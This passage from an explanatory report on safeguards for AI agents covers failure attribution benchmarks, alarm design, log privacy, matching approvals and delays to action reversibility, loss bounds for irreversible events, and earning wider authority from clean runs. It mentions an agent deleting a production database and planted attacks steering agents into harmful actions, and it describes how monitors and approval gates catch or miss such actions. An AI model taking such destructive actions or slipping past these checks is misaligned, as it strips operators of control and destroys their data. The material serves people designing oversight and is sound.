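| A step at most one away from the right one | 41–42% |
| A step at most three away | 59–61% |

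An engineer who read the predicted step and the three steps on either side would therefore find the decisive error in about 60% of these logs. That saves time when a log has a hundred steps. But these results are too weak to let a program decide by itself which agent to switch off or which step to undo. *DeFA* uses step-by-step reading as a baseline for newer methods, so the table doesn't show the limit of what models can do.

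Newer benchmarks try to make the labels more reliable. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although inserted errors may differ from natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) tests methods on both inserted and natural errors, after removing data that would reveal where errors were inserted.

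Some failures have no single cause. *DeFA* notes that some Who&When Pro runs have several acceptable answers, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates explanations for each of several steps that contributed to a failure. At PocketOS, removing any one of six contributing factors could have prevented the failure, so naming one decisive step would have hidden five other places to add protection.

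These benchmarks score models against a label and don't measure how accurately people find the step. Yang and colleagues give an idea of how hard the task is for people. They compared 395 disputed claims with the original records and couldn't settle 56 of them (14%), because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the time. More complete logs would have helped settle those 56 claims more than closer reading would.

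Attribution also starts only after someone has discovered the failure. All 184 logs in Who&When come from failed jobs, but an operator whose system fails silently doesn't know which logs to examine.

### Alarm overload, privacy and unread logs

A detector that performs well in a test can raise mostly false alarms in daily use if errors are much rarer there. In the test of Yang and colleagues' detector, about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, and 91% of the alarms were right. Suppose the shop had a refund checker with the same error rates, which flagged 87% of wrong decisions and 2.2% of correct ones. If ten of the shop's 1,000 daily decisions were wrong, the checker would raise about nine correct alarms and 22 false ones a day, so only about 28% of its alarms would be right.

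A clerk who keeps finding false alarms may start to dismiss them all. The shop can send fewer alarms by grouping them, so that 100 unusual refunds on sale items produce one message. Each alarm should come with a specific response, such as holding the refunds in that category. If an alarm never leads to a response, the shop should adjust or remove it.

An agent can do some of the sorting. Somarouthu explains that a drop in availability at Kiro could come from a capacity problem, a fraud attack, a faulty release or a badly set alarm, and the triage agent investigates the cause. But an agent that wrongly dismisses an alarm creates another silent failure, so the random audit should include dismissed alarms.

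Detailed records can also harm the people they describe. A refund log may contain customers' addresses and complaints, and sometimes details about their health. SWE-chat, the collection of conversations that Yang and colleagues used, was released after one program had removed personal information and another had removed login credentials. Removing credentials also protects against accidents, because an agent might find and use a login left in a log.

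Removing too much information makes errors harder to investigate. Yang and colleagues found that missing code, images or information about the running program could make a claim impossible to check. The shop can avoid part of this conflict by storing the order number and a link to the customer's message instead of a copy. The message stays in the customer system, under that system's access limits and deletion dates. But the shop has to keep the message for at least as long as it expects an error to go unnoticed, or the evidence will be gone before anyone looks for it.

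Finally, a log doesn't shorten detection time if nobody reads it. With six entries per decision, the shop's agent produces 6,000 entries a day. One person should be responsible for reading a daily summary and following up on anything unusual. The shop can measure its detection time by occasionally inserting a harmless error and timing how long someone takes to report it. If that takes five days, the shop should use five days in its damage formula, even if the log recorded the error within a second.

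## Choosing between the measures, and what they cost

No organisation can apply every measure to every action. A two-day wait before each edit to a draft email would make an agent useless. An audit next week would come too late to save a database that the agent deletes today. The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can repair the action's effects and how often the agent takes it.

### Matching measures to actions

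*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by how well someone can recover from them. It suggests that an agent act alone when an action changes nothing, and act and then notify someone when the system can restore the earlier state. Under this policy, if a later action can only offset the harm, the agent asks first or stays within an approved budget. It always asks when recovery needs outside help, and never takes irreversible actions on its own. The "person" column below largely follows this policy.

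| Action | Scope | Gate | Second check | Person | Delay | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and reversible, such as editing a draft reply | Only the records the task needs | Format check and rate cap | None | None | None | Small random sample |
| Rare and reversible, such as changing a web page | Permission for this task only | Saves the earlier version first | If many customers will see it | Receives a notice afterwards | None | Every case |
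| Compensable, such as paying a refund | One tool with capped amounts | Full rules and a tested compensation | Yes, if it catches enough errors | Decides disputed and large cases | Hours or days, if errors cost more than waiting | Random sample and daily totals |
| Irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database | No permission, unless the work requires it | Refuses without approval for this exact action | Evidence that doesn't come from a model | Approves every case | As long as an error may take to appear | Every case |

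*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns against merely listing a system's safeguards. An agent may need approval to delete a file but not to send a message, and a rollback may restore the code while the message stays public. The designer therefore has to check every safeguard for each kind of action. Limiting the agent's scope comes first because filtering actions at run time usually can't make an agent with broad tool access safe, as *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues.

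The policy for which actions need human approval can be simple. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that responds to cyberattacks. It can isolate an email or end a login session by itself, but a person has to authorize anything permanent, such as wiping data.

Deciding which row an action belongs in is harder. Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if the earlier state was completely recorded, whoever restores it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels, again with AI help, he agreed with 75 and chose a more cautious class for 67. This suggests that a first draft may be too lenient, though the review was not an independent test, because it relied on a single reviewer who saw suggested answers.

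The right row can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In eight other tests, someone edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's edits every time.

Reversibility is also separate from the size of the harm. Each refund in the shop's misreading was compensable, but together they cost $100,000.

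### How one measure changes the value of another

Different measures often catch the same errors, so their benefits don't simply add up. Suppose the refund agent makes ten ordinary mistakes a day. The checker stops about 4.5 of them, and the clerk recognises 80% of those as mistakes, which leaves 6.4 uncaught. The chance that a refund is wrong falls from 1% to 0.64%, and the best holding period shrinks from 1.4 days to about half a day. If the checker shared none of the agent's mistakes, only 2.8 would remain uncaught, and holding refunds would no longer be worth the delay.

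For a database deletion that could cost $1 million, adding an approval step that catches 80% of errors only shortens the best waiting period from about 12 days to 9. Large possible losses can justify several layers of protection, but small ones often justify only one or two.

These calculations cover ordinary errors. If the checker shares the agent's misreading of the policy, it stops none of the resulting refunds, and the holding period is as valuable as it would be without the checker.

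### Can review and undo replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, for some irreversible harms, neither review nor reversibility can replace prevention. They use "prevention" to mean making the action impossible, for example by withholding the permission it needs.

Let θ be the smallest loss from one irreversible event, p the highest plausible chance of such an event in one session of the agent's work, and w the share of sessions that counts as the worst cases. If p is smaller than w, then without prevention:

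> average loss over the worst share w of sessions ≥ θ × p / w

If p is larger than w, the average is at least θ. When this minimum exceeds what the organisation is willing to lose, no amount of review or undo is enough. The proof has three steps:

1. The loss consists of a recoverable part and an irreversible part. By assumption, review and undo reduce only the recoverable part.
2. Even unlimited review and undo can therefore only bring the recoverable part to zero, and the irreversible part remains.
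3. Sessions with an irreversible event make up a share p / w of the worst sessions, and each costs at least θ.

In the example, θ is $50,000, p is 0.594% and w is 1%, so the minimum is about $29,700. The organisation accepts only $2,500. Most of the simulated events cost more than $50,000, and the simulated average is $147,979.

A later result concerns monitoring while the agent works. If irreversible events happen at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a period T is:

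> 1 − e^(−Λ × T)

If events happen once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is 9.5%. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding monitors or making them react faster doesn't change this chance, because each event is over the moment it starts.

The theorem assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. This holds for an audit of last week's payments, but not for an approval or holding period before a payment leaves. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if it can block the action. If review blocks a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum shrinks to (1 − q) times its original value. In one of their own simulations, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines.

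The monitoring result no longer holds if some time passes between the start of an action and the point when it can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee count a mandatory delay or a confirmation step as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do. With that definition, the result is correct but narrower than it sounds. At PocketOS, monitoring the agent didn't prevent the deletion, but a 48-hour delay could have.

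Without the assumption about review, the average loss depends on how many irreversible actions the review stops. It would have to stop at least 98.3% of them to bring the loss from $147,979 to below the $2,500 limit. If it stopped 89%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's auto mode stopped, the average loss would be about $16,300, more than six times the limit. This is not a forecast, because Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative and stopping a shell command differs from stopping a payment.

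The number of irreversible events also depends on the number of sessions. In the simulation with review, the chance of such an event never falls below about 0.066% per session, so a million sessions a year would produce at least about 660 events.

Approvals and delays can help prevent errors. If an action must not go wrong even once, the organisation should not give the agent permission to take it. Fokou recommends requiring human approval where the agent's work includes irreversible actions on outside systems, such as sending emails, because restoring a saved copy of the agent's own files can't undo them.

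### Widening authority on evidence

An organisation can also give an agent little authority at first and extend that authority as evidence accumulates. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the usual stages. The agent begins in shadow mode, where it proposes actions and a person decides. It then acts with human checkpoints before important actions, and later acts alone within fixed permissions.

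To decide when to move to the next stage, the organisation needs to know what a clean record proves. If an agent fails at rate f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

> upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

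| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3 / n is inaccurate for fewer than about 30 runs. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use that formula to criticise trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Both work for a company that makes an execution gate. They propose requiring 59 clean runs in a row for ordinary shell commands and 149 for changes to a program's business logic, which correspond to failure rates of 5% and 2%.

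Their rule restarts the count after every failure, which makes it weaker than it appears. An agent that fails 2% of the time will eventually have 149 clean runs in a row, on average after 965 approvals by their calculation. Fixing the number of runs in advance and counting the failures is safer. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7 / n, and with two it is about 6.3 / n.

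A run also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the clerk recognises 80% of errors, the shop needs 3,750 apparently clean runs instead of 3,000. Taneja and Weber also point out that runs approved by a person measure the agent and the reviewer together, but the organisation needs to know how the agent performs alone. In shadow mode, the shop can record the agent's proposals before the clerk sees them and count every wrong one as a failure, including those the clerk would have stopped.

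The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists changes that can make an earlier permission outdated, such as a different model, a new tool, a new sub-agent or a new phase of the task. For example, the same coding agent may move from testing software to releasing it, where its mistakes reach customers. Its clean test runs are weak evidence of how safely it releases software, so the count for that task starts at zero. A new model also needs a new count, because it may make different mistakes.

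The shop could collect 3,000 refund decisions in three days. Collecting 3,000 examples of a monthly action would take 250 years, and the model would change long before then. A clean record is therefore most useful for frequent actions.

Even a long record of runs can miss rare, large losses. Suppose an action destroys $1 million of data once in every 10,000 runs, an average loss of $100 per run. There is still a 74% chance that 3,000 runs will all be free of this failure. The bound applies only to how often failures happen, so it doesn't limit the loss from each one.

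An agent's authority therefore needs a ceiling that good performance can't raise. In Zhang and Zhang's design, the user sets this ceiling when granting permission. Evidence can extend the agent's authority up to the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling itself. Taneja and Weber's gate has a similar limit. For 13 of its 33 types of action, including software releases and destructive commands, the agent can't act alone, however long its record is.

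### What developers do and give up

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for users. Fifteen limited how freely their agents could adapt, for instance by fixing the steps or the form of the answers in advance. Fourteen checked their agents' results, eight restricted the agents' tools or how the agents could use them, and seven had people confirm or revise the agents' actions.

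| Difficulty with safeguards | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|
| They take engineering work to build and maintain | 22 |
| They can behave inconsistently, often because they use models themselves | 17 |
| Mature safeguards don't exist yet | 13 |
| They can make the agent less useful, flexible or accurate | 12 |
| They compete with other business priorities | 10 |
| Deadlines leave too little time for them | 9 |
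| They need extra computation | 6 |

One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Another had turned an adaptable agent into a predefined workflow. Lee and colleagues conclude that companies make products more agentic and then make them less agentic to control the risks.

The counts come from interviews at one company, with developers who had already worked on these risks, so they don't measure how common each difficulty is elsewhere. These measures don't always make a system less useful. One of the permission systems that Sharma and colleagues tested removed much unneeded access without reducing the number of completed tasks. In many cases, a predefined workflow may be the better product.

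### Safeguards that cause accidents

Perrow's work suggests a serious objection to adding safeguards. Each safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, as the new safety device did at Three Mile Island. A developer in Lee and colleagues' study made the same point about using one model to check another: "you are introducing another point of failure".

The objection applies mainly to measures that add parts, whereas reducing scope removes them. If the shop removes the production login from its test agent, the two systems have one less way to affect each other. A designer should therefore remove unnecessary authority before adding checks, and use a simple rule instead of a second model where the rule works as well. The designer should also test what happens when each added check crashes or blocks a needed action, as Uber's braking delay did.

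### Safeguards that people switch off

Safeguards work only if teams leave them on, and many Claude Code users had skipped permission checks. The delay usually comes from waiting for people rather than from the software. Taneja and Weber's gate typically added 67.6 milliseconds to each action. In their trial, an agent followed 53 sets of instructions for using various tools. Having a person review every action the gate held or blocked would have meant 3.2 interruptions per set. Letting ordinary shell commands run without review would have reduced this to 0.5.

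Requiring fewer approvals can also reduce protection. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recorded agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, a rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have required 1,895 approvals, while a rule limited to severe actions would have required 1,087. But in 29 runs with a successful planted attack, the first rule would have required approval for the harmful action 18 times, and the second only nine times. Accidents may follow a different pattern, but an organisation should measure how much protection it would lose before it removes approval requests.

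*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rules that tighten when the system is uncertain or detects a possible attack. This keeps routine work fast, but fixed caps and random audits are still needed for mistakes the agent makes confidently.

### Better models

If models keep improving, some safeguards will stop being worth their cost. For example, the clerk's $4 review of a $2,000 refund pays for itself when 1% of these refunds are wrong, but not when 0.1% are. The shop should then stop reviewing every one and keep only a random audit.

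But organisations tend to give better models more to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, argues that failures become more severe as agents move from giving advice to making changes, so the limits must also become stricter. The survey presents this as a design rule, not a measurement. For example, if a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes but handles payments 20 times as large, the expected harm doubles.

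Better models are also harder to prove safe from experience. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the count starts again with each new model, which may be every few months. An organisation can justify removing a check on frequent, low-stakes actions fairly quickly, but it may never have enough evidence to do so for rare, irreversible ones.

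### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires some of these measures for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that selects job applicants would.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect problems, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this.

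These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*. Neither article of the law sets a maximum error rate or a length of time an action must wait, so providers still have to choose both for each system.
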